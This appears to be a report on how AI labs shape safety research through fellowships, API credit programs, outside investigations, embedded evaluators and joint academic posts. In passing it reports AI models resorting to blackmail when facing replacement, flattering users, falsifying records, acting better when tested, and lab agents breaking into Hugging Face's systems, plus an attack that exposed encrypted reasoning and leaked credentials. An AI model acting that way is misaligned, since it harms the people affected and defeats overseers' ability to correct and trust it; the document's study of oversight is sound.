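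Fellows also learn how to run experiments. In the subliminal learning project, the student model's preference for owls could have come from hints hidden in the numbers. Two ways to test that were filtering the data and using a different base model for the student. Reading about these tests in a paper can't teach someone to think of them or to decide which to run first on a limited budget. MATS's Anthropic mentors build some of this training into the program. They pitch projects at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences. The person who pitched a project becomes its main mentor. Fellows can also pitch their own ideas.

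Fellowships can also provide practical help. Dan Valentine, who now works at Anthropic, recalls that his MATS mentor got the team access to more models and a larger computing budget, and introduced its members to future collaborators. Johannes Treutlein, also now at Anthropic, says MATS matched him with the researcher Evan Hubinger, whose projects would otherwise have been harder to join.

These accounts come from MATS's own website, which features satisfied alumni, but its alumni survey supports them. When MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 stronger CVs, 24 professional connections and 21 references from mentors. Alumni could apparently give more than one answer, so the numbers don't show how many people benefited mainly from contacts, but they suggest that a mentor's name and network matter about as much as the lessons. Stricter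 secrecy might reduce what a lab mentor could teach without making her reference any less valuable.

### Recruitment and access to the field

Critics can say that these programs are hiring schemes for the labs. Anthropic is open about this and asks for candidates who would like to work there. An employer learns far more from four months of joint work than from a day of interviews, and the programs aren't expensive. If a fellow costs $125,000 and 35% of fellows join, the company spends about $360,000 for each new employee and also gets the other fellows' research.

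Fellows can also go on to become mentors. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow under Hubinger in 2023, and her paper on steering the behavior of an open-weight Llama model won an award at a leading language-technology conference. She then joined Anthropic, mentored several MATS cohorts and was listed as a possible mentor for Anthropic's own 2026 fellows. Each step makes sense for her and the people she trains, but a field that grows this way will learn much of its judgment about good research from a few lab teams.

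The effect of hiring these people depends on what they would otherwise have done. If they would have worked on advertising software, a move to Anthropic's safety team is a gain for AI safety. If they would have become professors or joined an evaluator such as METR, the lab has gained someone who understands its models well and the public has lost an independent judge of them. The labs' salaries probably make the second case more common than it would be if nonprofits could match them.

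Labs also influence the field's agenda through these schemes, most clearly through the choice of topics. Anthropic describes its fellows' questions as some of its own highest priorities, and lab staff propose the projects. This is enough to produce the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. A fellow who wanted to examine whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments would probably not find a mentor there proposing such a project. MATS has a wider range, with tracks in AI governance, theory and biosecurity, and mentors who are independent of the labs.

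There is less reason to think that lab mentors suppress unwelcome results. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 frontier models from several companies in simulated offices, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. When a model faced replacement or a conflict with its goals, it sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail. A 2023 MATS paper, whose co-authors include Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman, found that five leading AI assistants consistently told users what they wanted to hear. It attributed this partly to the human ratings that companies use in training, because raters sometimes preferred a convincing flattering answer to a correct one.

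Another MATS paper, from August 2026, described an attack that worked against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three companies whose employees mentor at MATS. AI models often work through a problem in steps before they answer, and providers send these steps to customers only as encrypted text. Alexander Panfilov, Joachim Schaeffer and colleagues passed an encrypted block from a strong model to a weaker, less protected model from the same provider, which printed the hidden reasoning in plain text. The researchers also decoded 315,320 blocks that customers had left in public code repositories and recovered 182 credentials from them. They told the companies before publishing and proposed fixes.

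All three studies are about model flaws, which the labs themselves want to find. They show that a lab's mentors will put their names on unfavorable findings about its products, or at least that a program with lab mentors will publish them. They can't show how a mentor would react to a project on the company's conduct, because fellows rarely get the chance to start one.

Defenders of the programs argue that they bring in people whom universities and companies would have overlooked. Anthropic has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half of its fellows are international, while Anthropic's visa rule excludes most of the world. About 10% of those who graduated from MATS before 2025 had started their own organizations. Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an evaluator that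 checks on labs. Hobbhahn thinks Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders got to know one another's work there.

These programs are still hard to get into. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. Language models screened out applicants who clearly fell below the minimum and scored the rest. Mentors then ranked the best 600 or so, and MATS made about 120 offers. For experimental projects, research skills made up half of the initial score, and MATS multiplied that part by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the mentors' topics. A physicist could therefore have scored up to 20 points out of 100 lower than an AI safety student with an equally good research record. That adjustment may be a sensible way to find people who will do well in 12 weeks, but it works against the outsiders MATS says it wants.

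The published success rates cannot show whether the programs create safety researchers or mostly select people who would have become safety researchers anyway. Seventy-five percent of alumni work in the field, but each had beaten 17 other applicants for a place, if earlier rounds were as competitive. A better test would compare people who just received offers with those who just missed them. MATS could do this because its mentors ranked the finalists and put some on waiting lists. If the near misses were working in AI safety two years later almost as often as the fellows, the programs would mainly affect which mentors people learn from and which employers they join.

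## Access to models, from API credits to evaluators placed in the lab

A researcher can accept a lab's funding, or spend months working for a mentor there, and still have access only to the models that any customer can use. Labs grant deeper access separately, at roughly five levels.

| Level | What a researcher can study | What stays out of reach | Who grants it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
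| Paid API | How public models respond to prompts | Weights, training data, unreleased models | Anyone in a supported country can buy it | The lab suspends the account or retires the model |
| Free API credits | The same | The same | Lab staff choose among applicants | The credits run out or expire, or the lab suspends the account |
| Early or less restricted models | Dangerous capabilities before release or without filters | How the lab trained the model and uses it internally | The lab invites a few testers | The test period closes |
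| Access under a confidentiality agreement | Internal records that bear on an agreed question | Everything outside the agreed scope | The lab, by contract | The agreed work is finished |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal models, tests and records, on the lab's premises | Whatever the lab keeps back, such as customer data | The lab chooses the organization and may vet its staff | The lab stops hosting, since no law obliges it to continue |

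The levels of access don't follow a strict order. Someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement may be able to read a model's internal records but not run the model.

### The public API and free credits

Anyone in a country where Claude is available can open an account and start sending prompts right away, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). This is enough to measure behavior, such as how often a model flatters its users, but much less useful for finding the causes, because customers have only black-box access (they can't see the model's internals) and can rarely retrain the model. Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) through its own API, though Amazon's cloud service has a preview version for Claude. Outsiders also can't repeat their experiments after a lab retires the model they used. Anthropic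 reopens some retired models in special cases, at the standard price.

Free credits let researchers use the same models without paying. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program supports research on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Successful applicants normally get $1,000 in credits for the standard models, but no access to non-public ones. Staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands in a week and doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, so they can't tell whether they were rejected because their topic was too far from the company's priorities.

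OpenAI's Researcher Access Program also offers up to $1,000 in API credits. The credits work on any public model and expire after 12 months, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants must belong to a university, another research organization or a nonprofit that does research, and OpenAI reviews their proposals four times a year. Researchers who move to another university can't take their credits with them. The program covers a broader range of subjects than Anthropic's, including fairness and the effects of AI on society. It also invites proposals on how OpenAI's models work "mechanistically", though API credits are an odd way to support that research because an API shows what a model writes but very little of the computation behind it.

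How much research $1,000 pays for depends on the experiment. Labs charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. At $5 per million tokens that the model reads and $25 per million that it writes, which is in the range labs have charged for their stronger models, a researcher could ask 100,000 short questions, each with 500 tokens of prompt and 300 of answer. That would be plenty for a study of flattery, with $250 spent on the prompts and $750 on the answers.

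Tests of AI agents use up the money much faster, because an agent rereads its history before each step. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often an agent falsifies its own records when its task is impossible. Each run takes 50 steps, and at each step the model reads an average of 40,000 tokens and writes 1,000. One run costs $10 for reading and $1.25 for writing, so $1,000 pays for 88 runs. If the agent falsifies records in one run in 20, the researcher should see it about four times. If it does so in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at all is only 8%. Discounts for text that the model has already read could pay for several times as many runs, but the researcher could still easily miss a rare failure. An Anthropic fellow, by comparison, has about $60,000 for computing over four months.

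Researchers who receive credits from either company must still follow its usage policies. OpenAI's policies require users to obey the law and not to harm themselves or others, among other things, so a study of flattery or reasoning mistakes carries little risk of violating them. Jailbreak research carries more risk because it involves sending prompts that the policies may forbid. Anthropic takes action whenever an organization's prompts reach its threshold for violations, whatever their purpose, and a more systematic study is more likely to reach that threshold because it sends more of these prompts. OpenAI invites proposals on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but it doesn't exempt researchers from its policies either. Researchers can appeal if OpenAI suspends their accounts by mistake.

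Anthropic suggests two ways around the problem. Researchers who focus on jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty, which pays for reports of weaknesses. Those who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can have that employee ask for an exemption, and if the company approves, it labels their account as exempt. Two researchers with identical projects could therefore get different permissions because only one of them knows somebody at Anthropic. Many people make such contacts through fellowships, so a fellowship can lead to better access later.

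Credits aren't a secure resource. The official rules of Anthropic's similar credit program for scientists let the company cancel, change or suspend the program at its sole discretion, and participants give up any claim over the decision. The public terms of the safety program don't discuss cancellation. A researcher who has already received $1,000 in credits would lose little if the program were canceled, and the larger risk is losing the account halfway through a study.

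### Testing models before release

Anthropic gives only a very small number of partners access to its non-public models, which they test before release. OpenAI has similar partners, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as confirming, or adding evidence to, the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. Testers sometimes need a version without the usual filters. If a public model refuses to write malware, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter stopped it, and the difference matters if somebody later gets past the filter.

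Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three problems with that. A model can do harm inside the company before its release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also realize it is being tested and behave better than usual.

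Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator and soon did. But the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a strong example in support of it. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Outsiders who test only models awaiting release would never have seen that prototype.

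### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026), describes the conditions of their access in unusual detail.

The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned to spend two days there at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used to coordinate, and roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, for free and without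 its cybersecurity filters. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, equal to 400 grants from the Researcher Access Program. They accepted no payment.

The investigators couldn't run the internal prototype. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure for evidence, so they had to ask for datasets. OpenAI supplied more of them on several occasions.

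OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and looked in those transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, and a new check suggested that the investigators now had the agents behind more than 95% of the relevant activity. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead them. Still, a less careful team might have published conclusions based on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence, and the correction depended on OpenAI agreeing to hand over more.

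The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They noticed no deliberate deception, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it.

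The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Six resembled questions METR had proposed before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of the company's planned fixes. The Decoder reported that METR wants much more access for a thorough investigation, including the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data for similar incidents. Without that access, the investigators could explain what the agents did far better than why OpenAI's training had led to it.

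OpenAI had a good deal of control over the published text. It agreed at the start that the investigators could broadly describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and they made some changes in response. They told readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

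In a footnote, Wijk and two colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, at least at the margins, though they stand by their claims and conclusions. Evidence of this pressure is rare, and they deserve credit for disclosing it. Other evaluators may well feel the same pressure without mentioning it.

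### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who are employed by an outside body but work inside the lab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access, too few resources or no influence over the labs' decisions.

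Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture could probably meet that standard, because a single client is unlikely to matter much to a firm of its size, but it would still have a commercial relationship to protect.

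The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, goes much further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said it can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

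METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio is in the lowest. It has the narrow task of reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, much like a contractor under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and won't need approval to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

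These terms came out of a negotiation. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR probably had some bargaining power, because few organizations could do the job and Anthropic had made its promise publicly. A less established evaluator might have had to accept the lowest tier.

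The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5 and examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, whereas in October it had described only narrow redactions. It is unclear whether the work fell under the October terms or a separate agreement.

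Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. That is believable, since an account of how AI speeds up research at a leading lab could help its competitors. But because of the redactions, readers can't check METR's reasoning. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

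OpenAI took longer. In the meantime, it fired three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, whom MATS had listed as a mentor, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't settle the question. But Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators can learn from them.

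On November 16, OpenAI named its first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

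| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, data and intermediate versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
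| What the lab keeps back | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Data it withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI approves a request |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence | Nothing on internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions |

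OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavorable. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved and can suggest others. It can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell readers so. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a looser approach at Anthropic, which encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

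Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the Hugging Face attack came mostly from such a model. But OpenAI lets Transluce give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but the public wouldn't know what it had read.

Several researchers told Boise State Public Radio that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was glad that OpenAI had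 done anything without being forced to. But he also noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI had presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and hadn't mentioned Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

### Whether embedded evaluators are still outsiders

Embedded evaluators have a strong claim to be outsiders. Like METR, Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI beyond free computing and similar support. METR, Transluce and Apollo don't need the lab's approval for their conclusions. An Anthropic employee couldn't announce that the company had removed most of the best evidence from a report, but METR did. The investigators at OpenAI found the gap in their first set of transcripts because they had a reason to distrust the set, and an internal team in a hurry might not have had one.

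The argument for calling outside evaluators partly insiders is based on what happens before they write their findings. The lab chooses the organization, agrees the scope and, at OpenAI, approves the organization's individual staff members or the OpenAI employees they may talk to. Goodfire can only just be called an outside organization. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

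Anthropic has compared its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The access is similar, but METR has less authority than bank inspectors do. A bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home, and its regulator can order it to change. METR has to persuade Anthropic to let it in, and if Anthropic ignores its findings, METR's only recourse is publicity.

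An evaluator's dependence on the lab does less damage when it tests a specific claim than when it gives a broad verdict on whether the company is safe. Apollo is testing specific claims, such as the claim that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight. A lab that opens its records for such a test takes a risk, because Apollo may publish that the claim is false. When the evaluator is giving a broad verdict, the lab can leave its weakest areas out of the scope. The Hugging Face report was useful on the agents' conduct but could not assess OpenAI's repairs.

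One piece of evidence about the pressure to be polite is encouraging. OpenAI chose METR again less than three months after METR's staff helped write a report on how hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The report also praised OpenAI's cooperation, so this doesn't show that a lab would invite back someone who accused its managers of negligence. Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests OpenAI approves or declines, and the two plan a broader assessment in early 2027. If Transluce's first report is harsh and the second round still goes ahead with wider access, the worry about dependence would look much weaker.

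## Joint appointments and moves between labs and universities

Some researchers join a lab's staff while keeping a university post, unlike embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab without joining its staff. Researchers with joint appointments usually have duties to both employers, and these duties can conflict. Others move between labs and universities over a career.

### Ways to belong to both sides

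The table gives the usual pattern for six arrangements. Individual contracts vary, and labs rarely publish theirs.

| Arrangement | Usual ties to the lab | Duties to the lab | Duties to the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time lab post with a professorship | All five | Confidentiality, review before publication | Approval, limits on outside time, disclosure of the conflict of interest |
| Lab post during leave | All five until the professor returns | Confidentiality, which continues afterwards, and review of papers from the lab work | Approval of the leave and the outside post |
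| Student internship | All five for a few months | Confidentiality, review before publication | The department's rules on internships and theses |
| Seat on a board or advisory body | Access, often money | Confidentiality, and for a director, loyalty to the organization | Reporting the seat as outside work |
| Secondment to a lab | Access, often supervision | Confidentiality, possibly review before publication | The ordinary rules of the employer, which still pays |
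| Move from a lab to a university | Money, if the researcher keeps shares | Confidentiality about the old job | Disclosure of the shares |

A part-time lab post also affects a professor's work at the university. Professors who know that a method failed inside the lab probably can't explain to their doctoral students why the idea is a bad one. Lab mentors have the same problem with fellows, but professors are also responsible for their students' education.

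A student intern has much the same ties to a lab as an employee but less bargaining power. If the lab withholds a paper, the intern may lose a thesis chapter, whereas an established professor has other papers.

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organization and usually keeps paying them. A university researcher on secondment to a lab could therefore get internal access without being paid by the lab. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a similar position, except that METR directs their work. A lab can also lend its own staff to a government body, and would usually keep paying them.

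Former lab employees can still have financial and legal ties to the company. Those who keep shares gain when its value rises, and confidentiality duties normally outlast the job. METR's ban on donations from lab employees doesn't mention former employees who still hold shares.

### What universities regulate

Universities generally limit the time professors spend on outside work. George Washington University's *One-Day-A-Week Rule Guidance* allows full-time faculty an average of one working day a week during the academic year. Michigan State University's *Conflict of Commitment Policy* allows an average of four days a month, and UC Santa Cruz's *Campus Academic Personnel Manual* allows up to 39 or 48 days a year, depending on the appointment.

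George Washington University's *Faculty Outside Teaching or Research Guidance* requires approval from a department chair, a dean and the provost for paid outside research. The requirement doesn't cover work outside the academic year, so a professor could apparently do paid research for a lab over the summer without their approval.

A half-time lab job takes more than one day a week, so a professor who wants one has to reduce the university post or take leave. Michigan State's limit on outside work doesn't apply to a professor on unpaid leave who has an approved dual appointment, so that professor could work full-time at a lab.

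These limits deal with conflict of commitment, which is about whether the university gets the time it pays for. The University of California's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) leaves conflict of interest to other policies. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, use a definition from professional ethics, under which a person has a conflict of interest if others rely on their judgment and they have an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable. By that definition, according to Bosten and Kleinberg, an academic who also has a company affiliation always has a conflict, whether or not they act on it. A professor who never exceeds her one day a week could still be the wrong person to judge the lab that employs her.

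Two employers may also claim the same idea. A faculty contract posted on a union's site as *Outside Activity and Conflict of Interest* requires faculty to get the university's specific approval before waiving rights to work or inventions from an outside job, and to give the outside employer a copy of the university's intellectual property policy. A lab that expects to own whatever its staff invent would have to negotiate with the university as well as the professor.

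### Four people with two roles

Boaz Barak holds a kind of post that these time limits don't allow for. Since fall 2025, he has divided his time between Harvard, where he is a professor of computer science, and OpenAI, where he works on the alignment team. He still has ordinary faculty duties, and Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak* lists him as a co-director of undergraduate studies in the spring. He also has grants from the National Science Foundation and two other US government bodies, so public money supports a researcher on a lab's staff.

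Barak teaches Harvard's course on AI safety. On its website, Barak (2025) posted a note about the potential conflict of interest with his job at OpenAI. He encouraged students to use several companies' models and told them to contact him, the other teaching staff or the school's administration if his job bothered them. He said he would consider the course a great success if its graduates worked in AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. The course is running again in fall 2026, and John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, spoke on October 8, according to Barak's (2026) lecture notes.

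The note is a good way to handle the risk that Barak favors his employer's products or steers students toward jobs there. It does less about confidentiality, because Barak presumably knows things about OpenAI's models that he can't share in a lecture, and students can't tell when he is leaving something out.

Roger Grosse also holds two jobs, as an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, though he doesn't state how he divides his time. At Anthropic he works on training data attribution, which means finding the training examples responsible for a model's behavior. An academic can develop such methods on an open model with public training data, but finding out why Claude behaves as it does requires Claude's training data, which outsiders almost never see. Grosse's post at Anthropic therefore gives him access that a research grant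 wouldn't.

Schmidt Sciences' page *Roger Grosse* publicly lists both Toronto and Anthropic as his institutions for a senior fellowship he received in 2024. Anthropic doesn't necessarily give his students in Toronto the same access it gives him. For most students, a job at the lab is probably the only way to get that access, and one of his former doctoral students now works on his team at Anthropic.

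Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has authority over OpenAI without being on its research staff. He sits on its board and chairs the safety and security committee. He is also a cofounder and the chief technical adviser of Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. When he joined the committee, its job was to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, according to the university's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. Fortune (2025) later reported that the four-person committee could halt the release of a system it found unsafe.

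The committee appears to have used its power to delay model releases, which no embedded evaluator can do. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's nonprofit governance, cites Kolter's testimony to that effect in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes Kolter as an independent director. In corporate governance, that usually means a director who isn't one of the company's managers, though he may have other ties to it. Kolter owes duties to the organization he oversees and sees confidential information about it. That puts him in a good position to stop a release, but makes it hard for him to give the public a neutral verdict on OpenAI, even though he also holds a university post.

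Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and then advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he is a full member of the foundation's board and of Kolter's committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

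Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI. The foundation explained in a footnote that he will recuse himself in that job from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. This is a much stronger safeguard than disclosure, because it keeps him from judging OpenAI or its competitors for the government. But evaluating frontier models was a large part of his work at CAISI, so the government loses much of his help on the subject he knows best.

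### Movers in the co-authorship network

These four are prominent and may not be typical. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

In the map of individuals, each author is a point, and a line joins any two people who have shared a paper. A line from a paper with *n* authors has a weight of 1/√(*n* − 1), so a line from a two-author paper has a weight of 1, and each line from a five-author paper has a weight of 0.5. This keeps papers with very long author lists from dominating the map. Chains of shared papers connect over 95% of authors in a single group.

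The students then calculated each author's betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two other people. Suppose Ana, Ben and Eve write a paper at a lab, and Eve then moves to a university and writes another with Carl and Dina. The four people other than Eve form six pairs. Ana and Ben are linked directly, as are Carl and Dina, but the other four pairs are connected only through Eve, so she is on the shortest path for four of the six. Everyone else scores zero, and Ana and Ben would still score zero if they wrote ten more papers together.

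Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. The students report that this group was overrepresented at every cutoff they used. Most of its members were mid-career researchers who had changed employers. Graduate students who published at a university and then took a job in industry or at a nonprofit were a minority. So the group includes people like Barak, who holds two posts at once, but seems to consist mostly of people like Eve, who has moved from one employer to another.

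The 60% and 10% figures can both be right only if about 300 of the 1,815 authors are above the 75th percentile for betweenness, rather than the expected 454. This is probably because most authors have a betweenness of exactly zero, as does anyone with only one paper in the collection, since their co-authors are all directly linked to one another. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the authors above it are those with any score at all.

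This also makes the result less striking. An author needs at least two papers in the collection to have any betweenness, and usually needs two to show two affiliations. Prolific authors would be overrepresented among both the movers and the best-connected people even if changing jobs didn't improve anyone's connections. To show that movers connect the field, the students would need to compare them with people who have written as many papers but didn't move.

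They also mapped the links between institutions, which grow with the number of authors on each side. A ten-author paper counts for about 3.3 if two institutions supply five authors each and 2.3 if the split is nine to one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any other institution. But the labs ranked much lower than elite universities on eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong links to other well-connected institutions. The students conclude that the labs are surprisingly insular.

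That is plausible, since a lab with its own models and hundreds of researchers needs outside co-authors less, and confidentiality makes outsiders harder to include. Hiring may also contribute. When a lab hires an academic it used to work with, their next joint paper may list only the lab, so it no longer shows a link between two institutions.

The students see the field as a "trading zone", where universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge, money and computing power without giving up their autonomy. They point out that institutions were only slightly more likely to work with others of their own type. On a scale where 0 means type makes no difference and 1 means institutions work only with their own type, the figure was 0.087. But a map of shared papers can't show whether the partners kept their autonomy, because it doesn't show who chose the question or who could stop the paper.

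The biggest weakness is how the students chose the papers. They picked them by hand, starting from landmark papers and following social media, two forums and the publications of prominent researchers. They wanted the papers that people in the field consider canonical, and checked their selection against four reading lists. One was Barak's Harvard syllabus, so an OpenAI employee unintentionally helped define the field in which the students measured OpenAI's position. The post is also an unreviewed early draft, and the students asked readers to look for errors in the data.

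Readers soon suggested additions to the collection. One commenter noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including papers from similar fellowship programs would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students agreed that they should test a larger, less selective collection. They had avoided a keyword search because they feared it would distort the picture of a fragmented field.

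They also conceded that fellows might list their graduate programs as their affiliations, which could make universities look more central than they are. If a Berkeley doctoral student spends a fellowship on a project that an Anthropic researcher designed, and lists only Berkeley on the paper, the map shows a link between Berkeley and Anthropic even though Berkeley may have had nothing to do with the project. The students planned to check how often this happens. Until they do, their finding that universities are central is weak evidence of where the ideas and supervision came from.

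### How rare the combination is across the sciences

Joint posts at a university and a company are uncommon in science as a whole. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined 22 million articles by 15 million authors in 40 countries, published between 1996 and 2019. About 16% of authors listed more than one affiliation in 2019, up from about 10% in the late 1990s. Most of these authors combined academic institutions, such as two universities or a university and a research institute.

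When computer science authors listed several affiliations on an article, only 4.2% of the combinations were between a university and a company. The highest figure for any field was 4.6%, in engineering and environmental science, and most fields were under 3%. These are shares of author listings with several affiliations, not of all scientists. In 2019 about 15% of all author listings had several affiliations, so if computer science is typical, fewer than 1% of its author listings combine a university with a company.

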